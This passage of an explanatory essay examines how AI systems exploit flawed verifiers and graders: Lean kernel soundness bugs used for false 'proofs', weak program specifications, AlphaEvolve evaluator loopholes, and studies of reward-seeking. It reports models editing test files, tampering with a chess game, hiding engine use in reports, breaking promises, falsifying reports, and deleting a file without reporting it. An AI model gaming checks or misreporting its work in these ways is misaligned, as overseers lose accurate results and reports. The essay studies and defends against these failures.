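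The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" made with AI assistance, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura explained the error in an August postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The logic behind Lean was sound, but its implementation in the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated data type definitions. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this, because another part of Lean checks such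 definitions before they reach the kernel, but a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel can avoid that earlier check.

A week-old version of nanoda also accepted the "disproof", because of an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had fixed a week before the report about Lean. It did check the part of the proof that the official kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted something there. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

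In September, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more soundness bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), the first bug occurred because the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later results depend on the order of the comparisons. In the second, a test returned "no" when it should have rejected the input. The third was a memory-management error that could occur only on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

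The security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct. According to the company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the flaw was in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel's logic. The researchers found it while testing an AI tool for reviewing code.

All these cases came from people who were testing Lean or demonstrating a flaw. As of December 2026, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The `apply?` proofs are arguably an exception, since nobody asked DeepSeek's model to use that bug, but its outputs do not show whether it was trying to exploit anything. That bug and Meituan's nine patterns are evidence of what training on a flawed verifier can produce.

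The kernel bugs are evidence of what AI models can do when people direct them to look for flaws. One of OpenAI's agents turned a reported kernel bug into two working exploits. A prover is less likely to find such an exploit by chance during training, because this requires a carefully constructed input and a partly finished exploit gets no reward. Stronger models might construct one deliberately, so the lack of known cases is only somewhat reassuring.

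### What the defences leave open

An axiom audit lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It exposes the gaps left by the `apply?` bug and any new axiom a prover has added. It also shows whether a proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that accepts the result of a compiled program and so requires trust in the whole compiler as well as the small kernel. But a theorem with altered definitions or a proof that exploits a kernel bug can pass this audit.

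Comparing statements deals with altered definitions. The standard program, comparator, takes the statement from a trusted file and checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement from permitted axioms. It relies on a kernel to check the proof. An earlier kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, did not affect comparator because the exploit had to run in the same process as the kernel (Lean 4.32.1 release notes, 2026). But according to the release notes for version 4.32.2, the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" could be exploited even with comparator.

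Independent kernels reduce this risk because a false proof must get past several programs. They work best when they are written separately. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because part of its code was translated from the original. Nanoda's record on the four bugs below is mixed.

| Bug in official Lean | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|
| Missing check (Collatz "disproof") | The bug was absent, but an older version accepted the proof because of another bug |
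| Answers that depended on order | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| Test that failed to reject bad input | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| Memory error | Nanoda was unaffected |

Lean's developers have also hardened the official kernel. Since version 4.34.0, for example, it checks the rules it generates for each new data type instead of assuming they are correct. These checks can stop some undiscovered bugs, but only if they produce kinds of error the developers anticipated.

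The strongest defence so far is a checker with its own proof of correctness. Breitner's Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is consistent. This also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might contain a contradiction. The proof does not cover everything needed to run the checker, such as the computer's hardware. Con-leche is also built with Lean's own tools, and the memory error in September was in the software that runs Lean programs, so it makes sense to keep using other kernels too.

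People can also look for tricks by reading the code. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* notes that everyone who reviewed Kumar's "disproof", including the AI model Claude, spotted the cheat. Its author still bets that within a year a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny. A trick would be harder to spot among 17 million lines, and for proofs of that size mathematicians depend almost entirely on the checkers. They still have to read the statement themselves, because con-leche can confirm that Axiom's theorem follows from its 5,600 lines of definitions, but not that those lines define the right groups.

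## Does program synthesis deliver programs that meet the specification?

A program, like a proof, can be correct for the wrong statement. For programs, the statement is the specification, and it usually has two parts. The precondition P determines which inputs are allowed, and the postcondition Q determines which outputs are right for a given input. In program synthesis, a computer receives the specification and has to find a program p such that

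Q(x, p(x)) holds for every input x that satisfies P(x).

The formal objective is 1 for a program that meets this condition and 0 for any other.

### Learning from counterexamples

It is much easier to find a program that is right on a few inputs than one that is right on all of them. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) builds on this with a loop:

1. A proposer finds a program that meets the specification on every input collected so far.
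2. A checker searches all allowed inputs for one on which the program fails.
3. If the checker finds such an input, it adds it to the collection, and the loop starts again.
4. If the checker proves that there is none, the loop stops and returns the program.

Suppose the program should return the larger of two whole numbers a and b. The postcondition is that the result is at least a, at least b, and equal to one of them.

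| Proposed program | Counterexample (a, b) | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Return a | (0, 1) | 0 is less than b |
| Return b | (1, 0) | 0 is less than a |
| Return a + b | (1, 1) | 2 is neither a nor b |
| Return a if a ≥ b, otherwise b | None | |

The third program is right on both inputs collected by then, so a test suite with only those two would have accepted it.

If the loop returns a program and the checker is correct, the program meets the specification on every allowed input. This worst-case guarantee comes entirely from the checker.

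The loop is guaranteed to stop if there are finitely many candidate programs and each check finishes, because every counterexample rules out at least the program that failed on it. With infinitely many candidates, it may run forever. Suppose the task is to return the absolute value of any whole number, and the proposer starts with "return x" and adds a special case for each counterexample. After −1, −2 and −3, the program has three special cases and still fails on −4. The checker can also fail to reach an answer, since by Rice's theorem no checker can correctly decide whether every program meets the specification.

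Language models can now act as the proposer. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026), a model had to infer a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from examples of strings inside and outside the set. After each proposal, an exact program compared it with the target and returned strings on which the two differed. The success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 3.2% with ordinary prompting to 38.1% in one collection, and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another.

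The models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted examples they had already been given, which a classical proposer never does. Liu and colleagues therefore added an inner loop that tests each proposal against all earlier counterexamples and prompts the model to repair any failures. The models also tended to fit the examples with needlessly complicated expressions, much like the special cases above, so the researchers limited expression length and instructed the models to prefer simple expressions. Their loop stops after a fixed number of attempts.

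### Models that write a program and its proof

For most programming tasks, no program can exactly compare a candidate with the target, so the model has to supply a proof that its code meets the specification, and a verifier checks the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* introduced the name "vericoding" for this and collected 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in routine steps of the proof, while Lean usually needs a more detailed proof.

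The researchers tested nine language models. A model had five attempts at most tasks and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. These are the success rates, leaving out a large group of Lean tasks with weaker specifications:

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 68% | 82% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 31% | 44% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 18% | 27% |

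The models wrote plausible code easily and struggled mainly with the proofs. Verus proofs must also cover machine details, such as numbers too large to store. The researchers suspect that the models did worst in Lean because the Lean code they were trained on was mostly mathematics.

The Lean results improved quickly. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, retested 423 of the Lean tasks, chosen for the quality of their specifications. Under nearly the same procedure as in 2025, the newer model GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5%. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library. It solved 60.3% of the tasks with ten calls to the model per task, and 95.0% with 50. The 2025 procedure had evidently limited the models' scores. For short programs like these, finding code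 and a proof that pass is no longer the main obstacle.

### A sorting specification that accepts the empty list

One of the benchmark's tasks, LC0033, should produce a program that removes duplicates from a list of whole numbers and sorts the rest, so that [5, 3, 5] becomes [3, 5]. In ordinary notation, its postcondition for an input l and an output r is

for every x: x ∈ r ⇔ (x ∈ l and count(x, r) = 1), and r is sorted,

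where count(x, r) is the number of times x occurs in r. A language model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted its proof.

The proof is valid. If r is empty, "x ∈ r" is false for every x. The count is always 0, so "count(x, r) = 1" is also false, which makes the whole right-hand side false. Two false statements are equivalent, so the first condition holds for every x. The empty list is also sorted.

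From right to left, the equivalence only requires x to be in r if x is in l and already occurs once in r, which is true of any list. It was presumably meant to force every number in l into r, but it lets the program omit any of them, so the specification accepts every increasing selection of numbers from the input. For the task's example input, whose correct output is [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], it accepts 2⁶ = 64 different outputs.

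A correct version fixes the count of every number:

for every x: count(x, r) = 1 if x ∈ l, and count(x, r) = 0 if x ∉ l, and r is sorted.

Now exactly one output is acceptable for each input, and the empty list is acceptable only if the input is empty. It would be tempting to repair the original by moving the brackets:

for every x: (x ∈ r ⇔ x ∈ l) and count(x, r) = 1, and r is sorted.

However, this requires r to contain every whole number, which no finite list can do. Engineers would probably notice this mistake sooner, because no program would pass.

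The benchmark's researchers inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. They call these valid tasks, though not the ones they intended. The success rates therefore measure how often models meet the written specification, and some of those successes would be useless to a programmer.

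Training models to pass a verifier can make weak specifications a bigger problem. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, rewarded language models for Dafny programs that passed verification. The reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had partly learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their attempts, and the pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks and training methods differed, these figures don't show how much of the 58.1% came from exploitation.

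### Verified programs with almost nothing to prove

A verifier also accepts a program that has no postcondition. Dafny still checks properties such as termination, but it proves nothing about whether the output is right. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happens in a published system that uses a language model to write Dafny code and then translates the code into Python. They rebuilt the system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on three collections of programming problems. The last two columns are shares of the accepted programs.

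| Problems | Accepted by Dafny | With any postcondition | With a postcondition that uses a definition from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The system worked as designed. The example in its prompt had no postcondition, only test cases that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks at run time. But someone who read that 99.1% of the programs were "verified" would probably think Dafny had proved their outputs correct.

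The 1.9% figure may be too pessimistic because, as Vempaty and colleagues point out, a postcondition such as "the result is 2x" can be complete without using a separate definition. The 5.3% figure does not have this problem, and it means that about 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs came with no proved claim about their output.

Even a postcondition that uses a definition from the specification can be too weak. The researchers give the example of a definition, MaxCorrect, that accepts any non-negative number, so a program that returns 0 as the maximum of [5, 3, 7] passes verification. Their system requires every program to have a postcondition tied to the specification. On two collections of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

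### Testing the specification

Several methods from 2026 test the specification separately from the program. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines three of them:

- **Triviality.** The verifier tries to prove that the precondition excludes every input or that the postcondition accepts every output.
- **Known cases.** A program evaluates the specification on outputs known to be right or wrong, and on inputs that it should exclude.
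- **Comparison.** The verifier tries to prove that the specification is equivalent to a reference with precondition P₀ and postcondition Q₀. This takes four proofs: P ⇒ P₀, P₀ ⇒ P, Q ⇒ Q₀ and Q₀ ⇒ Q.

The triviality test would not flag LC0033, because the postcondition rejects some outputs, such as [5, 3] and [3, 5, 5] for the input [5, 3, 5]. The second test would flag it only if the known wrong outputs included an incomplete one, such as [3] or the empty list. Comparison with the corrected version exposes the flaw, because the empty list satisfies Q but not Q₀.

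Wang and colleagues applied the tests to 13,716 files in which language models had written specifications and proofs for 762 tasks. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed all three tests. Checking against known cases flagged 23.6% of the accepted files, and Verus could prove only 63.2% of the rest equivalent to the reference. Those it could not prove equivalent may still be correct, since the solver may fail to find a proof that exists, and the comparison also includes inputs that the precondition excludes.

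Some reference specifications were also flawed. In 84.1% of the accepted files flagged by the comparison, at least one failed proof suggested that the model's specification was stronger than the reference. This can mean that the model's specification is too strict or that the reference is too weak. The researchers reviewed 61 selected references and found probable defects in 36. Restoring a missing guarantee to one of these made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 files that had failed the comparison.

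Some checks need no reference. If a task has exactly one right output for each input, engineers can use the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts at most one output per input. The original LC0033 would fail this check. But a wrong specification can pass it, since "the output is the empty list" also allows only one output.

An existing program can sometimes take the place of a reference. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that reads code written in the proof assistant Rocq and generates a theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. Nobody has to write that specification by hand, but a faithful translation also preserves any mistakes in the original.

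### Proving a narrower property

Engineers can avoid much of the difficulty by proving a weaker property than full correctness, such as that the program never reads or writes memory it shouldn't. This property means much the same thing for almost any program, and violations of it are a common source of security holes.

Suppose engineers prove that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to 1,000 bytes, as long as it runs in a single thread. The proof covers every input within that limit, which testing can rarely do, but it does not cover larger inputs or runs with multiple threads.

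A program can also be free of memory errors and still produce the wrong output. For example, a sorting program could always return an empty list without causing a memory error.

Even a complete proof about a program's source code does not cover the other software the program needs to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with automatically generated inputs and finding a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs.

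### Programs evolved to raise a score

Many problems have a numerical score to maximize rather than a pass mark. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for programs that score well. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes the search as a loop. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes modified versions. An evaluator, usually written by the user, runs each new program and scores the result. The model then works from the higher-scoring programs in the next round.

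For most of their problems, the programs were themselves search methods. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and was scored on the best object it produced. One slow call to the language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates.

The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in the rest (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert in the right field might have taken a few months to get any one of these results, while the team needed a day or two. Google DeepMind (2026) has since reported further records, including better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which concern the patterns that every sufficiently large network must contain.

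One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. The best known selection had 110 points. Other researchers suspected that 112 was possible but had not found such a selection after months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after researchers advised it to look for nearly symmetric patterns. A short program can confirm that the 112 points are valid, but ruling out 113 would take a separate proof.

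A search can miss the maximum even when the score is exact. In a problem about finite geometry, AlphaEvolve's construction fell well short of a known one until the researchers mentioned in the prompt that a better one existed. With this hint and the same score, it matched the known result up to lower-order terms, so the initial shortfall was a learning gap.

### Loopholes in the score

AlphaEvolve's users also report many gaps in their checkers. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, writes in *math discovery at scale* that the system was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their verification code. For example, it used degenerate solutions or took advantage of scoring that was too lenient on approximate solutions.

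Some loopholes came from conditions that should hold everywhere but that the evaluator checked only at separate points. Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks the 11 points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

is 0 at all 11 points and negative everywhere in between, so it passes.

A bound on the slope closes this loophole. If the slope is never steeper than L and the grid points are a distance h apart, the function can fall by at most Lh/2 between a grid point and the midpoint of an adjacent gap. A value of at least Lh/2 at every grid point therefore proves that the function is never negative. Here L is about 31.4 and h is 0.1, so the evaluator would require values of at least 1.57, and f fails. This check also rejects some valid functions that come close to 0, but a finer grid lowers the threshold.

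Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, encountered a different loophole. To help prove that a geometric procedure for simplifying a shape eventually ends, the search sought a quantity that keeps falling at each step, apart from limited delays. Early candidates relied on data that revealed how far the procedure had advanced, such as the number of certain surfaces it had created. A candidate that subtracts such a growing count from a starting value will fall whether or not the shape gets simpler. Bérczi restricted the data available to candidates and required them to give the same output for the same data.

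The next version scored perfectly on 71 test shapes, but a conjecture based on it had a counterexample. Bérczi added counterexamples and other difficult cases to the tests, and AlphaEvolve then found a function that succeeded on all 100. This resembles the CEGIS loop, but a mathematician looks for the counterexamples and no checker covers all possible shapes, so the result is still a conjecture.

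The evaluator can also test fewer cases than the instructions cover. One problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n × n grid so that each row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator scored programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. The researchers plotted one of these programs' results for every n, and it performed inconsistently on the other sizes.

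### Why a better score also improved the search

A search is most likely to exploit a loophole when its score gives no credit for partial progress. If the score only separates success from failure, nearly all early candidates get the same value, so the search cannot favor the ones closer to a solution. The first candidate to score higher may be one that exploits a mistake in the evaluator. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (Bérczi, 2026), which describes work on three other problems, reports that without a smooth score that rewards partial progress, the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes.

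The same paper explains this kind of scoring with a simple packing problem, in which the task is to place equal circles in a square with sides of length 1 and make them as large as possible. An evaluator could let the program propose both the positions and the radius and then subtract a penalty for overlaps. If the penalty is too small, the program gains by letting the circles overlap. Bérczi's evaluator accepts only the centres and calculates the radius itself:

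r = min(smallest distance from a centre to an edge, half the smallest distance between two centres).

The program can no longer overstate the radius or make the circles overlap. Every arrangement also gets an informative score. With two circles centred at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), the radius is 0.25. Moving the centres to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7) raises it to about 0.283, and the best possible value is about 0.293. A score that only tested whether circles of radius 0.29 fit would give both arrangements a 0, so it would not show that the second is better.

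Georgiev and colleagues used the same idea for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. AlphaEvolve proposed a path for the shape to follow, not the shape itself. The evaluator started with a shape that filled the corridor and removed every part that would leave the corridor while moving along the path. The remaining shape was always a valid sofa, and its size was the path's score. In a three-dimensional version with two turns, the evaluator counted only small cells that provably stayed inside the corridor along the whole path. This gave a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier proposal.

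A smoother score helped even where the researchers did not mention a loophole. In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, scoring by the distances between cylinders rather than the number of touching pairs made the search faster and more successful. Elsewhere, Bérczi's evaluator randomly relabelled the same graph several times and used the worst or nearly the worst result. Programs could then gain little from a lucky labelling, so the search favoured methods that work for any labelling.

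A score for partial progress is still a proxy, so the final answer has to pass the original test. In one of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve searched for 65 points in the plane with no three in a line and no eight forming a convex octagon. The evaluator counted the octagons, and the search reduced the count to one. This score was almost perfect, but it didn't improve the known bound, which would have required a set of points with no octagons.

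## Does a language model pursue the objective it is given or the one it expects to be scored on?

Unlike a maze agent or a Go program, a language model reads instructions, and its training data contain a great deal of text about how developers test and score AI models. It can therefore predict which responses will score highly, and these may differ from what the user asked for.

### What three theories predict

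Hubinger and colleagues describe an internal optimizer with its own objective. It might simply pursue a proxy for the training objective. But if it understands that training will change it whenever it scores badly, it might protect its own objective by doing what earns reward until nobody can correct it. They call this deceptive alignment.

If reward only shapes behaviour, as Turner argues, a model trained to pass software tests picks up the habits that led to passing them, such as writing correct code or skipping the difficult tests. It does not need a concept of reward to do this.

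Other researchers expect capable models to aim at reward itself, or at the approval of the grader, the program or model that scores their outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives a reason to expect this. Seeking the grader's approval earns a high score in almost any training environment, while most other habits do so only in some.

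These views lead to different predictions about a model that learns that its grader and its user want different things.

| View | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reward only shapes habits | The model keeps its habits, whatever it learns about the grader |
| The model has a different internal objective | It pursues that objective, or follows the grader to protect it |
| The model seeks reward | It follows the grader |

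If a model follows the grader in this situation, it has learned more than habits. But it may still be unclear whether the model is optimizing for the grader's approval itself or protecting some other objective.

### Why good scores do not settle the question

Let f(s, a) be the value of action a in situation s under the intended objective, and let g(s, a) be the reward the grader gives it. A model that follows the task chooses the action that maximizes f, while one that follows the grader maximizes g. If the grader is exact, f and g are equal, so both models choose equally good actions and earn the same reward.

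In CoinRun, researchers could reduce the failure by moving the coin in a few training levels. Adding examples doesn't fix the problem for a language model in the same way, because a grader scores those examples too. Compare a model that follows the task with one that predicts what the grader will reward. If the predictions are correct, the second model earns the same reward when the grader is right and more when the grader rewards a wrong answer. Extra examples therefore favour the first model only when the second mispredicts the grader, and further training can then improve the second model's predictions.

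If an exact verifier checks every output, it doesn't matter whether a correct answer came from a model that pursues the stated objective or one that pursues the grader's approval. The difference matters when the verifier is flawed or absent. A model that pursues approval will exploit the checker gap, where a flawed verifier departs from the objective. If the grader was correct throughout training but the model behaves badly where it expects no grading, the failure is a learning gap, because the model learned to pursue the grader's approval as a proxy for the objective.

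Tests of a model's behaviour have the same weakness as training, because a model may recognize them as tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. Another model treated a stated grader preference as a trap.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model can do this in some contexts but not others, for example on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

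One study measures reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about its grader and observing whether its behaviour changes. To change the belief, the researchers train the model further on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that treat a claim about the grader as true. If they put the claim in the prompt instead, the model might disbelieve it or suspect a test. The documents describe only what people and graders prefer, because if they described AI models acting on those preferences, the model might simply imitate those models.

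In one experiment, one copy of a model trains on documents stating that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. The researchers then give both copies the same programming tasks.

Early trials showed why the documents must describe two parties who want different things. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse the law, so it wrote comprehensions. A model that learns only what its grader wants could similarly assume that users want the same thing.

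Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often a model uses style f when it believes that the grader G prefers f and another party D prefers the opposite. The measure of reward-seeking is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

If a model uses comprehensions in 70% of programs when the grader prefers them and in 40% when users prefer them, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero. Before averaging across styles, the researchers convert each rate R to log-odds, ln(R / (1 − R)), because a style that a model already uses almost always can't become much more common.

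The researchers tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They had trained one version to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had favoured the grader even more, so training had moved this version in the expected direction.

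### What the measurements found

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between pairs that did not include the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to stated preferences in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

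Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table lists how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents claimed | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

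The gap in promise-breaking between the two beliefs was 16 points at the early checkpoint and 78 at the late one. Learning that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty changed little at the late checkpoint, since the model had broken its promise about as often before it trained on any documents. Learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly eliminated the behaviour. The gap also grew between checkpoints on a second test, in which the model could avoid negative consequences by falsifying regulatory reports.

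Training that rewards cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks, and both had learned to pass by editing the test files. This training raised the average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than how to edit them.

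Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour.

In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's website, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, so it does not show how common such answers are. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late checkpoints acted on the grader's preference in 39% to 42% of runs.

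These results are evidence against the view that reward only shapes habits, at least for this model. They do not rule out deceptive alignment, because a model that values the grader's approval would score the same on this measure as one that uses that approval to protect another objective.

Some evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activity to counteract this representation, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training.

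The study of o3 is limited to a single training run and mostly to short programming tasks. The extra documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs, although flaws in the documents cannot easily explain why the gap grew between checkpoints trained on the same ones. Finding no gap in another model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

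### A chess engine and an ambiguous instruction

Palisade Research tested whether models would cheat at chess by having them play to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 tampered with the game's environment in 88% of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted something similar in 36% of 123 runs. Ward argues that nothing malfunctioned, because the models pursued the objective they had been given.

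In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a more recent experiment with OpenAI's Astra. The prompt described the task as a test of "your ability to play chess" and set the score at 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final reports.

Hoang then wondered whether "your ability" includes the tools a model can use, especially if OpenAI trained the model to use tools. He added a file that defined the phrase as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, and otherwise left the task unchanged. Astra read the file at the start of all five runs, never used the engine, and lost every game.

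Five runs is a small sample, but if Astra still used the engine 90% of the time, the chance that it wouldn't use it in any of the five would be one in 100,000. Hoang also tried 41 shorter changes to the wording and tested the five most promising in ten new runs each. None of them explicitly prohibited the engine.

| Wording | Runs in which Astra used the engine |
|---|---|
| Original prompt with "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
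| "Your ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" instead of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| "Your ability", defined as "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| "Your ability", defined as "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| "Your ability", defined as "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| "Your ability", defined as "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Whether the original result counts as cheating depends on the objective. If the objective was the stated score, Astra achieved nearly the maximum, and the failure was a specification gap, because the testers wanted to measure something else. If the objective was for Astra to win by its own reasoning, a score that counts only wins has a checker gap, because it also rewards wins that come from an engine.

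The experiment provides some evidence that Astra was not simply pursuing the stated score. Only wins earned points, and Astra could have kept winning with the engine, but it accepted a score of 0 once the instructions were clear. A reward-seeking model could have done the same if it expected a reviewer to penalize it for using the engine. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary what Astra believes about the reviewer.

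Hoang concedes that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player should choose its own moves. Brendan Long raised the main practical objection in a comment on the article, where he argued that users need to know in advance that the model will do what they mean. Hoang could search for wording that worked because he already knew what kind of failure to look for.

Ambiguous instructions can't explain every case either. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. When the prompt had no rule against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test's own files. The strictest prompt, which listed prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from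 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when given anti-cheating prompts.

A model that exploits an error in its scoring program may also know that its user would object. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that did this showed awareness that users did not want it, and rejected such strategies when asked about them. Clearer instructions should prevent some of this behaviour, but a model that understands the intended task does not always perform it.

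### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a model cheats while working as an agent, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines figures from both sources.

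| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

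The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these figures compare companies, so they are weak evidence about change over time, but the drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests an improvement. The estimates are also quite uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. An average of 4% could mean that a model cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a user whose task resembles that one scenario would see far more cheating than the average suggests.

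Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team still needed and finished without reporting the deletion. Such behaviour is harmful, but it can result from carelessness as well as reward-seeking.

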